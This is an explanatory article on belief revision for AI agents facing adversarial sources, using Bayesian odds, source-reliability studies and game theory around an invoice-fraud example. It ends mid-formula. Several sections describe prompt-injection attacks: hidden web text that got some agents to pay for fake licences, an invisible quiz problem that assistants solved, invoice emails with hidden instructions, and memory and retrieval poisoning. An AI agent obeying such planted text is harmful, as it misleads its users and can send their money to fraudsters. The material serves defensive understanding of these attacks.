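# How AI agents should revise beliefs when some sources are adversarial

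## What an adversarial source is and why it changes the problem

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that reads information, decides what to do and acts, such as by sending an email, running code or paying a bill. Other people write much of what it reads, and some of them may want it to make mistakes. A source is *adversarial* when whoever controls what it reports gains if the agent believes or does the wrong thing. Deciding how an agent should revise its beliefs when some sources are adversarial is partly a probability problem and partly a computer security problem, because an attacker can give a language model instructions as well as false information.

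During a task, an agent may read messages from its user, web pages from a search, the output of its tools (a database, a calendar, an inbox), messages from other agents, and notes it saved to memory earlier. The developer's standing instructions usually come first. The language model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing inside that sequence marks one stretch as the developer's orders. The labels that developers add ("what follows is a web page") are more text in the same sequence, and the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to.

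Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. One is due, and before paying it the agent must judge whether the supplier has changed its bank details. An email, apparently from the supplier, asks for payment to a new account. Of the ten pages a web search returned about the supplier and how to pay it, six show the new account number, one shows the old number and three show neither. The agent's memory also holds a note it wrote three months ago, saying that the supplier was planning to move banks. The note lacks *provenance*, a record of where a piece of information came from and what the agent derived it from.

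Nearly all of this evidence agrees, but it would agree just as well if one fraudster had sent the email, put up the six pages and, three months earlier, published the text the agent used for its note. One of the two possible mistakes is also more serious than the other. If the agent pays the old account and the change is real, the supplier has to wait for its money until someone fixes the error, whereas if it pays the new account and the change is a fraud, the money is probably gone.

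### Belief as odds

Bayesian probability theory treats a belief as a number between 0 and 1 and gives a rule for changing that number when evidence arrives. Let C be the claim that the supplier has changed its bank details, and R the arrival of the email. Bayes' rule is P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / P(R), where the upright bar means "given". The same formula holds for the opposite claim, not-C. Dividing one by the other removes P(R) and leaves the odds form:

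P(C | R) / P(not-C | R) = P(C) / P(not-C) × P(R | C) / P(R | not-C)

The odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. That ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2 invoices in 100 follow a real change of bank details, so the starting odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A supplier that has changed banks sends an email like this one 90% of the time. When there has been no change, such an email arrives 1% of the time, because clerks make mistakes. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, which makes the new odds 90 to 49. The email therefore raises the agent's probability of a real change from 2% to 90 / (90 + 49), or about 65%.

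Each further report multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, provided that the reports are independent given whether the claim is true. A web page with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring the odds to 360 to 49, a probability of about 88%.

The result here depends mostly on the 1% figure, which assumes that false emails come from clerks' mistakes. A fraudster, unlike a clerk making a mistake, chooses what to write based on what the agent is likely to do next.

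### Noise, bias and adversaries

A *noisy* source makes errors that have no consistent direction. If each of n independent readings misses the true value by a typical amount s, their average misses it by about s divided by the square root of n, so the average of a hundred readings is about ten times as accurate as a single reading. A scanning tool that occasionally garbles a digit of an account number is noisy, and more scans fix the problem.

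A *biased* source errs in a steady direction, so the average of many readings settles on the truth plus the bias. An agent that has measured the bias can correct for it because it is steady. For example, a trade directory that takes six months to update its listings will often show an old account number after a change, but almost never a new number before one. A new number in that directory is therefore strong evidence of a change, while the old number is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

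An adversary picks the report after considering how the agent will respond to it. If the agent accepts a change of bank details that two web pages confirm, a fraudster puts up two pages, or five if the agent requires five. Error rates that the agent measured on past reports may then be of little use in judging the next one. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, notes that financial fraudsters sometimes build a reputation for trustworthiness in order to exploit it later. In the odds formula, the adversary raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is false, and does so for exactly those reports that the agent would otherwise have found most convincing.

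Some real attacks on agents show signs of this kind of planning. The security company Zscaler found a website that tried to make AI agents pay $1–5 for a worthless software licence. Amit Banker, a research director there, suspects the attacker chose such small amounts to stay within the spending limits that owners typically set for their agents, according to SC Media. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the prices.

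Whether a source is adversarial depends on who chooses its words and why. A false statement need not come from an adversary. Schlichtkrull distinguishes between rumours, which are false but not designed to fool anyone, satire, disinformation, and "botbait", which is disinformation written specifically for AI agents. One example of botbait is a fake marketplace listing that warns human shoppers away and leaves bots to buy. An adversary can also tell the truth but leave out the part that matters. A familiar address doesn't show that a source is safe, because if a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox, the address that sent honest invoices for years becomes an adversarial source.

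### What an attacker may control

Wording is the easiest thing for an adversarial source to control, including wording that people never see. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. Its visible text looked ordinary, but text positioned off the edge of the screen and metadata meant for search engines presented a $3 payment as a routine step for fixing an error.

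An attacker may also control how many documents the agent finds and how soon it finds them. The attackers behind the fake library filled the page with keywords to raise its search ranking, and they ran ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. If the agent with the invoice finds six pages that agree, one person may have written all six.

Attackers can also forge a source's apparent identity. Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its metadata named the real DeBank domain as its publisher. Email is similarly vulnerable. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The sample message came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, both of which helped it get past filters that judge messages by the sender's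 reputation.

Adversaries can also exploit timing. Schlichtkrull explains that fake charities do well just after a disaster because donors want to act before well-sourced evidence is available. An attacker can instead act long in advance. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, hidden text on a web page can become a stored "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later.

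These powers have limits. Zscaler tested agents built on 26 language models in a sandbox, with no real money at stake, and four of the models paid for the fake licence. In the DeBank test, two models accepted the fake site as real. One had seen only the fake site, and the other had seen it among other web pages that didn't include the real one. No model was fooled when it could also see the real site. An attacker who controls everything the agent sees on a question is in a much stronger position than one competing with a single good reference.

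### Three kinds of attack

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that the agent was meant to treat as data. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* makes the usual distinction between direct injection, which arrives in the user's own message, and indirect injection, which arrives in outside material such as a website or a file. Indirect injection is the kind that matters when the agent's user is honest. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless case in which Howard's team asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to write answer sheets for a school algebra quiz. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from it. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

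The sixth problem changed what the assistants took their task to be. It made no claim about the world for them to believe or doubt, so Bayes' rule, which governs how a report changes belief, offers no protection against it.

*Poisoned retrieval* exploits *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the practice of having a language model answer from documents fetched for the question. The attacker plants documents designed to be fetched and to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. For example, a baker might publish several pages titled "Which bakery has the best bread in the county?", each naming the baker's own shop. An assistant that searches for that question finds the pages because they match it so closely, and then repeats their answer. The attack fails if the search doesn't return the pages or if the model disregards them.

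Schlichtkrull introduced the term *attack by content* for an attack that misleads the agent with false or selective information and contains no instructions. In Schlichtkrull's example, two sellers each advertise airline tickets for £100. One adds an order to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is prompt injection. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If that promise is a lie, it is an attack by content, and a filter that looks for hidden commands won't detect it because it contains none.

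Schlichtkrull also measured how often such attacks succeed by giving 19 models sixty invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document. The model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for its user. On average, the models included it in 88.6% of scenarios, and the lowest rate for any model was 61.7%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Every scenario was an attack, so the results don't measure how well the models told misleading documents from honest ones.

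The three terms overlap. Poisoned retrieval describes how a text reaches the model, while the other two describe what the text does once there. A planted page may therefore carry an injected instruction, a lie, or both.

### Attacks reported in late 2026

Some recent cases come close to the invoice example. Mascellino reports that one of the attacks Barracuda described in October was an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI that summarised the recipient's inbox. The attacker wanted the AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. The AI did not need the power to pay anyone, because a misleading summary could be enough to make an employee wire the money.

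*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed later that month, on 22 October. It combined ordinary invoice fraud with instructions for email agents. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company and wrote mostly to financial controllers. They included invoices for around $88,000 from a cybersecurity firm they were also impersonating. They faked earlier replies to make the thread look established and added pressure with a 10% discount that was about to expire. The instructions for the AI were in white text one pixel high, encoded in invisible characters.

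This kind of fraud does not need the hidden text. Microsoft (2026) describes more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the target company's chief executive and asked its accounts department to pay nearly $50,000, supporting the request with a fabricated invoice and a forwarded email thread. The sender was trying to deceive people, but an agent reading the same inbox would have faced an attack by content.

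It is much less clear how often such attacks succeed against working agents. In July Proofpoint found criminals selling tools that write injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, from about $150 a month. It also judged that most reporting on prompt injection up to then had come from research and speculation. It suggested that criminals have little need to change their methods because deceiving people still works well enough. The cryptocurrency wallet behind the fake software licence had received payments, but Zscaler found they were larger than the price listed on the site, so they are not evidence that any agent had paid.

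### Discount, quarantine and ignore

An agent that suspects a source can respond in several ways. One is to *discount* the source's report, which means letting it change the agent's belief less than it would if the agent knew the source was honest. If the agent gives the supplier's email a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 90, the odds of a real change rise from 1:49 to 5:49, and the probability rises from 2% to about 9%.

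To *quarantine* a report is to process it where it can affect only a limited set of outputs, so that it cannot direct the agent's actions. For instance, a separate model with no access to payments could read the email and answer only yes or no to whether the sender asks for a change of bank details. If the answer is yes, ordinary software holds the payment and asks an employee to call the supplier on the number already on file. The email's author can then cause a phone call but cannot choose where the money goes.

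An agent *ignores* a report when it believes and acts as it would have if the report had never arrived. In odds terms, it assigns the report a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. An agent that believes the opposite of what a source reports is still using the report, and an adversary who expects this can mislead the agent by telling it the truth.

An agent can both discount and quarantine a message, since discounting limits what the agent believes and quarantine limits what the text can make it do. Quarantining and ignoring can be applied by rule to a whole class of sources. How much to discount a message, however, depends on how likely the sender is to be lying and on what a liar would have written.

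## Updating on a report from a source that may lie

An agent can decide how far to discount a report by listing the ways the report could have come about. Suppose the agent with the invoice replies to the email and asks the sender, yes or no, whether the supplier has changed its bank details. An honest sender answers correctly with probability h, whether the correct answer is yes or no. The sender is hostile with probability q, and a hostile sender always says yes, because only a yes brings in the money.

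If the change is real, the agent hears a correct yes from an honest sender with probability (1 − q)h, and a yes from a hostile sender with probability q. If there has been no change, an honest sender says yes only by mistake, with probability (1 − q)(1 − h), and a hostile sender still says yes with probability q. Dividing the first total by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a yes:

[(1 − q)h + q] / [(1 − q)(1 − h) + q]

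The top of this fraction is a probability, so it cannot be more than 1, and the bottom cannot be less than q. The ratio therefore never exceeds 1/q. With the 2% starting probability from the invoice example and an invented h of 0.95, a yes has these effects:

| Chance that the sender is hostile (q) | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Cap (1/q) | Probability of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | none | 28% |
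| 0.01 | 16 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 4% |

The cap stays the same even if honest senders are more careful. If they never made mistakes and q were 0.1, the ratio would be exactly 10 and the probability 17%. An agent that wants to be 95% sure before it pays needs a ratio of 931, which raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 19 to 1. A single yes can provide that ratio only if fewer than about 1 in 931 senders are hostile.

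A small q most weakens the reports that honest people rarely get wrong. The unprompted email in the earlier example had a ratio of 90 when there were no fraudsters. If 1 case in 100 involves a fraudster who always sends such an email, the ratio falls to 45 and the probability of a real change drops from 65% to 48%. If 1 case in 10 does, the ratio falls to 8 and the probability to 15%.

A "no" is different because only honest senders say it, so q cancels out and the ratio is (1 − h)/h, or 1/19, however many fraudsters there are. The agent can take an answer at full value when it goes against what an attacker would want. But the agent has to be right about what the attacker wants, since an attacker trying to hold up a genuine payment would say no.

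### Judging the claim and the source together

The same yes is also evidence that the sender is hostile, even before anyone has checked the claim, and this evidence is stronger when the claim is unlikely. An honest sender would say yes only 6.8% of the time, because real changes and mistakes are both rare, while a hostile sender always would. With q at 0.1, the yes raises the probability that the sender is hostile from 10% to 62%. If the agent had thought a change 50% likely beforehand, that probability would have risen only to 18%.

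The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built this two-way updating into a model in 2003. In it a reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one answers without regard to the truth, saying yes with some probability a. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with later alternatives. If r is the agent's trust in the source and p its belief in the claim, both before the report, then trust after a yes is

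pr / [pr + (1 − r)a]

When a source says yes to a claim, the agent's trust in it rises if p, the claim's prior probability, is greater than a, the chance that an unreliable source would say yes. Trust falls if p is less than a. Bovens and Hartmann usually set a to one half, which treats an unreliable source as a coin-flipper, so a yes raises trust whenever the agent already thought the claim more likely than not. For a fraudster who always says yes, a is 1 and a yes never raises trust. An agent that assumes unreliable sources are coin-flippers will therefore let an attacker gain trust just by agreeing with it. It will also put too much weight on the attacker's claims. If a source has a 10% chance of being unreliable, the likelihood ratio for a yes is 19 when unreliable sources are coin-flippers, but only 10 when they are fraudsters.

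After a source's first report, the probability that its claim is true depends on whether the source is honest, and an agent must account for this when the source reports again. Suppose the sender in the example says yes a second time, and an honest sender's two answers would err independently. The correct probability of a real change is then 15%. An agent that multiplies the odds by 6.6 twice gets 47%. An agent that keeps only one updated probability for the claim and another for the sender's honesty, and treats them as independent when the second report arrives, gets 17%, which is slightly too high. Merdes and colleagues point out that this shortcut also makes the result depend on the order in which reports arrive, which is hard to defend as rational. The exact method requires the agent to remember every past report. Under that method, the cap of 1/q applies to all of one source's reports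 combined, and to the combined reports of several senders if one person controls them all.

A more basic objection to judging sources by what they claim is that an agent that starts out wrong will lose trust in whoever corrects it. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model with a set to one half, an agent's trust in a source falls from 90% to 26% when the source asserts something the agent thought 2% likely, even if the claim is true. Henderson and Gebharter (2021) worked out the conditions under which Bayesian reasoners who also judge their sources end up polarised. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither this model nor its main rival avoids the problem of using beliefs that came from other people to learn whom to trust. An attacker can exploit this by planting a false belief early, which also discredits the honest sources that later contradict it. Where outcomes are known,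 checking reports against them avoids the circularity.

### What people do

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, ran five online experiments to test how a source's reliability affects belief in a claim and how the claim affects the source's perceived reliability. In one, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was on a scale from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. For example, the claim that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable speakers lowered them by 0.72. A repeat with 79 different people found a rise of 2.23 and a fall of 1.73.

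Other participants rated the speakers' reliability. Among 131 people, hearing an expected claim raised the rating by 0.45 points, and hearing an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 people, the rise was similar (0.51), but the fall was only 0.2, and the data were inconclusive about whether it was real. In the last experiment, 416 people rated a neutral claim. Those who had first heard the speaker say something expected rated it 0.64 points higher than those who had first heard something unexpected, although neither group differed clearly from people who had heard no first claim. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found that people at first judge a source less reliable when it supports an unlikely hypothesis.

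So people do update on the claim and the source together, roughly as the models require. But it is puzzling that unreliable speakers lowered belief. In the mixture formula, a source that might say yes regardless has a likelihood ratio that approaches 1 as q grows but never drops below it, provided honest sources are right more often than not. Belief should fall only if the speaker tends to say the opposite of the truth, or if a true claim would probably have been made by a more reliable speaker. The ratings don't show which of these, if either, the participants had in mind.

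*Disinformation elicits learning biases*, a paper in eLife, reports experiments in which people learned from sources they knew might lie. In the main study, 204 participants chose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw whether they had won, but one of three computer characters reported the result. The first always told the truth, the second lied in a random 25% of rounds and the third in 50%. Participants were told these rates in advance and quizzed on them.

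A report from the character that lied a quarter of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3. A report from the one that lied half the time has a ratio of 1, so participants should have ignored it. They nearly did, but it still had a small effect on their choices. In log-odds, the effect of a report on whether they repeated their choice was 1.41 for the honest character, 0.49 for the one that lied a quarter of the time and 0.25 for the one that lied half the time. Participants also gave honest reports extra weight when they followed a less credible report about the same pair of machines.

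An earlier study with 104 people found no learning from the worthless character. Its participants followed one pair of machines at a time instead of three, and the researchers suspect that following three made useless reports harder to filter out. They also acknowledge that their characters lied at random, whereas real liars have motives. The results therefore concern how well people apply a lying rate they have been given, and the main study suggests that they don't always apply it correctly.

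### Predictable liars and strategic ones

A source that is usually wrong can be as useful as one that is usually right. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge whether a blue or green policy was better for an imaginary planet, based on endorsements from news stations with five experts each. Each expert endorsed the better policy 75% of the time at a helpful station, but only 25% of the time at an "opposite" station. When an expert at the opposite station endorses blue, the likelihood ratio for blue over green is therefore 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. This is as strong a piece of evidence for green as a helpful expert's endorsement of blue is for blue.

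In one version, 123 participants learned the right answer after every round. Over 28 rounds they came to reverse the opposite station's reports, and were almost as accurate with it as with the helpful one. Another 111 participants got feedback only from a second, fallible panel. They did worse than chance with the opposite station in the first half of the rounds, and were mostly ignoring it by the end.

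Participants found slant harder to learn. At a third station, each expert endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was. The likelihood ratio for blue over green is therefore 1.8 for each blue endorsement and 0.2 for each green one. With three votes for blue and two for green, these ratios multiply to 0.23, which favours green by about four to one. After such a vote, participants with full feedback were, on average, nearly undecided, and those with fallible feedback showed no reliable sign of having noticed the slant.

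A strategic liar has no reason to keep to fixed habits. Suppose a liar knows which of two equally likely roads is safe and wants the agent to choose the other. If the liar tells the truth less than half the time, the agent does best to reverse the advice, and the liar then gains by telling the truth more often. If the liar tells the truth more than half the time, the agent does best to follow the advice, and the liar then gains by lying more. An equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, therefore requires the liar to tell the truth exactly half the time. The advice then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the agent should not change its belief about which road is safe.

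Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot verify. *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) gives two cases in which cheap talk conveys nothing useful. In one, whatever the sender gains, the receiver loses. In the other, the sender wants the same action whatever the facts are, as the invoice fraudster does. If a particular wording made the agent more likely to pay, every fraudster would use it, and the agent could not learn from it whether the change was real. In the invoice example, a yes is informative only because some of the people who say it are honest.

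Many sources share only some of the agent's interests. A seller, for example, may want the customer to be satisfied but also to spend a little too much. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's will, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In an invented example that uses the conditions in Wolitzky's notes, a repair firm knows what a job is worth, and any value from £0 to £1,000 is equally likely. The agent wants to spend exactly that amount, and the firm wants it to spend £100 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount it prefers.

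If the agent believed exact quotes, the firm would add £100 to every quote. But the firm can credibly report whether a job is small or big, meaning below or above £300. The agent then spends the average for that range, which is £150 for a small job and £650 for a big one. If the job is worth exactly £300, the firm would like the agent to spend £400, which is midway between the two amounts, so it is indifferent between the two reports. It prefers £150 for any smaller job and £650 for any bigger one, so it has no reason to lie about the size. If the firm wanted £250 extra or more, the agent could not trust even this report. An agent can often learn roughly what it needs from a vendor's advice, but it should put little weight on the exact figure.

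### What silence reveals

In cheap-talk models a sender can say anything, but in another family of models the sender can withhold facts but not misstate them, perhaps because the receiver can check. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman under this restriction. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer's best policy is to assume that whatever is missing is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

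If sellers can each prove a quality score from 1 to 10, and buyers treat a silent seller as average, sellers with above-average scores will prove them. That lowers the average among those still silent, so the best of them have a reason to speak too. This continues until only sellers with a score of 1 have nothing to gain from speaking.

The agent with the invoice can use this reasoning if it asks for something that a real supplier could easily provide, such as confirmation by phone from the number on file. Suppose a supplier that has really moved banks confirms within a day 95% of the time, and a fraudster never can. A day without confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/1, or 1/20, and lowers the probability of a real change from 12% to below 1%. Silence is much weaker evidence when the agent doesn't know whether the source had anything to say. Three of the ten web pages in the invoice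 example showed neither account number, which is almost no evidence because most pages about a company don't print its bank details.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. An agent can move its sources towards the verifiable end by asking for evidence that is hard to fake. If a hostile source can produce that evidence with probability s, the cap on the report's likelihood ratio rises from 1/q to 1/(qs). With q at 0.1, a check that one fraudster in a hundred can pass raises the cap from 10 to 1,000, while a better-written email would leave it at 10. If honest suppliers always pass the check when the change is real and never when it isn't, one successful check raises the agent's belief that the change is real from 2% to about 95%.

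### True but selected evidence

Checking that each statement is true offers little protection against a source that chooses which true statements to show. Suppose that 70% of a good seller's customers write favourable reviews, and 40% of a bad seller's do. A seller shows the agent three genuine favourable reviews. If the seller has only those three reviews, the likelihood ratio in favour of a good seller is (0.7/0.4)³, or about 5.4. If the seller picked them from twenty, the ratio is about 1.004, because a bad seller would almost always have three favourable reviews too. If the agent knows that the seller has twenty reviews and shows every favourable one, the same three reviews are overwhelming evidence that the seller is bad, because the other seventeen weren't favourable. The agent has to ask how many reviews there were and how the seller chose among them, and some of the attacks by content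 that Schlichtkrull describes exploit agents that don't.

A source can also select evidence earlier, by deciding what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both initially put the probability of a defendant's guilt at 30%. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and can design the investigation but must report its result honestly. The prosecutor's best design always incriminates guilty defendants and also incriminates 3 in 7 innocent ones.

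Out of 100 defendants, this investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Nobody lied or reasoned incorrectly. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as by acquitting everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

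Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a Bayesian's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief held before it. Here, a belief of 50% in 60% of cases and 0% in the other 40% averages to the judge's initial 30%. A persuader can therefore raise the judge's belief to t or more in at most 0.3/t of cases. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could obtain at most 33 convictions in 100 cases, at least 30 of them correct. If an agent starts at 2% and pays only at 95% or above, a persuader who designs the evidence can get it to pay in at most 2.1% of cases.

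That limit holds only if the agent knows how the source produces its evidence. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the investigation incriminates 1 innocent person in 100, when it incriminates 3 in 7. The judge then puts the probability of guilt at 98% after each incriminating result. Even with a 90% threshold, the judge convicts 60 defendants, half of whom are innocent.

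## Updating when the model of the source may be wrong

An agent will seldom know exactly how accurate honest senders are (h) or how likely a sender is to be hostile (q). If it has handled a hundred supplier emails without a confirmed fraud, q could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs like these. An agent can compute a range of answers from the plausible values of h and q, or it can change the updating rule to limit how much any single report counts.

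### A range of posteriors

Suppose the agent will say only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.3. With h at 0.95 and a starting probability of 2%, a yes has these effects:

| q | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Probability of a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 6% |

The answer ranges from 6% to 17%. If h could also be anything from 0.9 to 0.99, the range widens to 5%–25%. An agent that pays only at 95% or above doesn't need to narrow this down, because it would decide not to pay at any value in the range.

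These figures still assume that a hostile sender always says yes. Huber's contamination model, which dates from 1964, makes no assumption of that kind. It describes the data as coming from the distribution

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

where G is a distribution the analyst can describe, H is one about which the analyst knows nothing, and ε is the fraction of the data that comes from H. Huber had in mind measurements with normally distributed errors, a few of which had gone badly wrong.

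For the agent with the invoice, G is the honest sender and H can be any sender. If the agent is considering paying, the worst H is a sender who says yes only when there has been no change. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − ε)h / [(1 − ε)(1 − h) + ε], which is 5.9 when ε is 0.1. At the other extreme, H is a sender who says yes only when the change is real, and the ratio is 21. The probability of a real change therefore lies between 11% and 30%. Assuming that a fraudster always says yes gives 12%, which is close to the bottom of this range, so that simpler assumption does little harm here.

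The starting probability may be wrong too. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) applies the same mixture to the prior and studies the resulting range of posterior probabilities. If the agent's prior is 2% but it allows a 10% share for any other prior, the starting probability could range from 1.8% to 11.8%. A yes with a likelihood ratio of 6.6 then gives a posterior probability between 11% and 47%.

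Berger and Berliner also studied getting back to a single answer by picking the prior that makes the observed data most probable. In the invoice example, that is the 11.8% prior, because a yes is more likely if changes are common, and the answer is 47%. This is a reasonable way to correct an honest mistake in the prior, but it is risky against a fraudster, who can influence the choice of prior by writing the data.

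### When the range doesn't settle anything

One objection to using a range is that it may include both answers. Suppose the sender passes the check from the earlier example, which only one fraudster in a hundred can pass. If q is between 0.05 and 0.3, the probability of a real change is between 83% and 97%, a range that extends to both sides of the agent's 95% threshold.

The agent could act on the worst case in the range, or it could calculate which values of q would justify paying. In this example, q has to be below about 0.097. Judging whether fewer than about 1 in 10 senders are hostile is easier than estimating q, though the agent may be unable to do either.

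If an agent expresses complete ignorance about a claim with a prior that covers everything from 0 to 1, it can't learn from ordinary evidence, because its posterior will cover the same range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes this problem, called belief inertia. To learn anything, the agent has to rule out some probabilities at the start.

A stranger problem is *dilation*, in which the range of probabilities widens whatever evidence the agent sees. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives the example of a coin flipped twice. Each flip has a 50% chance of heads, but the agent doesn't know how the flips are related. Before the first flip, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 50%. After the agent sees the first result, the probability could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the second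 flip might always match the first or never match it.

An agent can lose a definite opinion by hearing from a source of unknown honesty. Suppose the agent gives a claim a probability of exactly 50%, and the source tells the truth with probability r, whether the true answer is yes or no. The claim's probability becomes r after a yes and 1 − r after a no. If r could be anything from 0 to 1, then after either answer so could the claim's probability, which leaves the agent with no opinion at all. An attacker who only wants the agent to stall could therefore give either answer.

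This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information is worth having before a decision. In a published comment on the paper, Constantinos Goutis replied that dilation adds no new uncertainty, because the agent never knew how the claim and the report were related, and the report reveals that ignorance. This diagnosis seems right, but the agent still has to decide what to do.

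Dilation requires uncertainty about whether the evidence supports the claim or counts against it. If the agent can rule out values of r below one half, a yes cannot lower its belief. In the contamination model with h at 0.95, a yes could count against the claim only if ε were above about 0.47. An agent that trusts most of its senders is therefore fairly safe from dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld concluded that robust Bayesians need not worry about dilation for now but shouldn't dismiss it, since nobody had measured how often it affects the questions people care about.

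### Making every report count for less

Another approach keeps a single answer but weakens the evidence. The simplest version raises the likelihood to a power ζ between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ζ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In odds form, a likelihood ratio L becomes L^ζ. With ζ at one half, the email that had a ratio of 90 now has a ratio of about 9.5, and the probability of a real change is 16% instead of 65%.

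Raising likelihood ratios to a fixed power doesn't limit the combined effect of many reports. Suppose the agent treats the six web pages that show the new account number as independent, each with a ratio of 4. Their combined ratio is 4⁶, or 4,096. Halving the exponent reduces this to 64, but a fraudster can bring it back to 4,096 by publishing six more pages.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derived a power that shrinks as the data grow. Ordinary updating conditions on the data being exactly what the agent saw. Their *coarsened posterior* conditions instead on a weaker event, that the uncorrupted data would have looked close to what the agent saw. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They also treat the size of the allowed gap as unknown, with an average of 1/α. The result is approximately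 a power posterior with

ζ = 1 / (1 + n/α)

where n is the number of observations. These n observations carry the weight of nζ, which never exceeds α. If the agent sets α to 2, the six pages count as 1.5 pages and have a combined ratio of 8. A thousand such pages would have a ratio just under 16.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the method with a test of whether a coin is fair. To tolerate corruption that shifts the share of heads by about 0.02, they set α to 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. When 51% of the recorded flips were heads, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin was fair eventually fell to nearly zero, while under the coarsened posterior fairness remained more likely than not. When 56% were heads, both posteriors made fairness unlikely once there were enough flips. The drawback is that the coarsened posterior never becomes certain, no matter how much honest data arrives.

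Coarsening was designed for small imperfections spread through a large dataset and is less suited to deliberate attacks. It reduces the weight of honest and planted pages equally, so six planted pages still outweigh one honest page, though by less. The protection it gives also depends on how it measures closeness. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) proposes using other distances, such as total variation, which limits the share of probability that two distributions can place differently. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, add that choosing the threshold can require running the whole analysis dozens of times. In their experiments, coarsening was often robust but failed in some simple situations.

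### Limiting how far one reading can pull

When the agent is estimating a quantity, weakening all the evidence equally may not help at all. Suppose it wants to know the usual price of a part and finds nine honest quotes, spaced 10p apart from £9.60 to £10.40, which average £10. An attacker then adds a tenth quote of £1,000, which raises the average to £109.

A Bayesian who assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £1 and has no prior view of the price gets the same £109. The 95% interval runs from £108.40 to £109.60 and contains none of the ten quotes. Raising the likelihood to the power one half widens the interval to £108.10–£109.90 but leaves its centre at £109.

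The normal model gives this answer because its penalty for a miss grows with the square of the distance. One miss of £990 is so improbable that the model gives a higher likelihood to an answer in which all ten quotes are far off. A penalty that grows more slowly fixes this.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, provide a general way to use such a penalty. They replace the likelihood with a loss function l(θ, x), which measures how badly a value θ fits an observation x:

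posterior ∝ exp(−l(θ, x)) × prior

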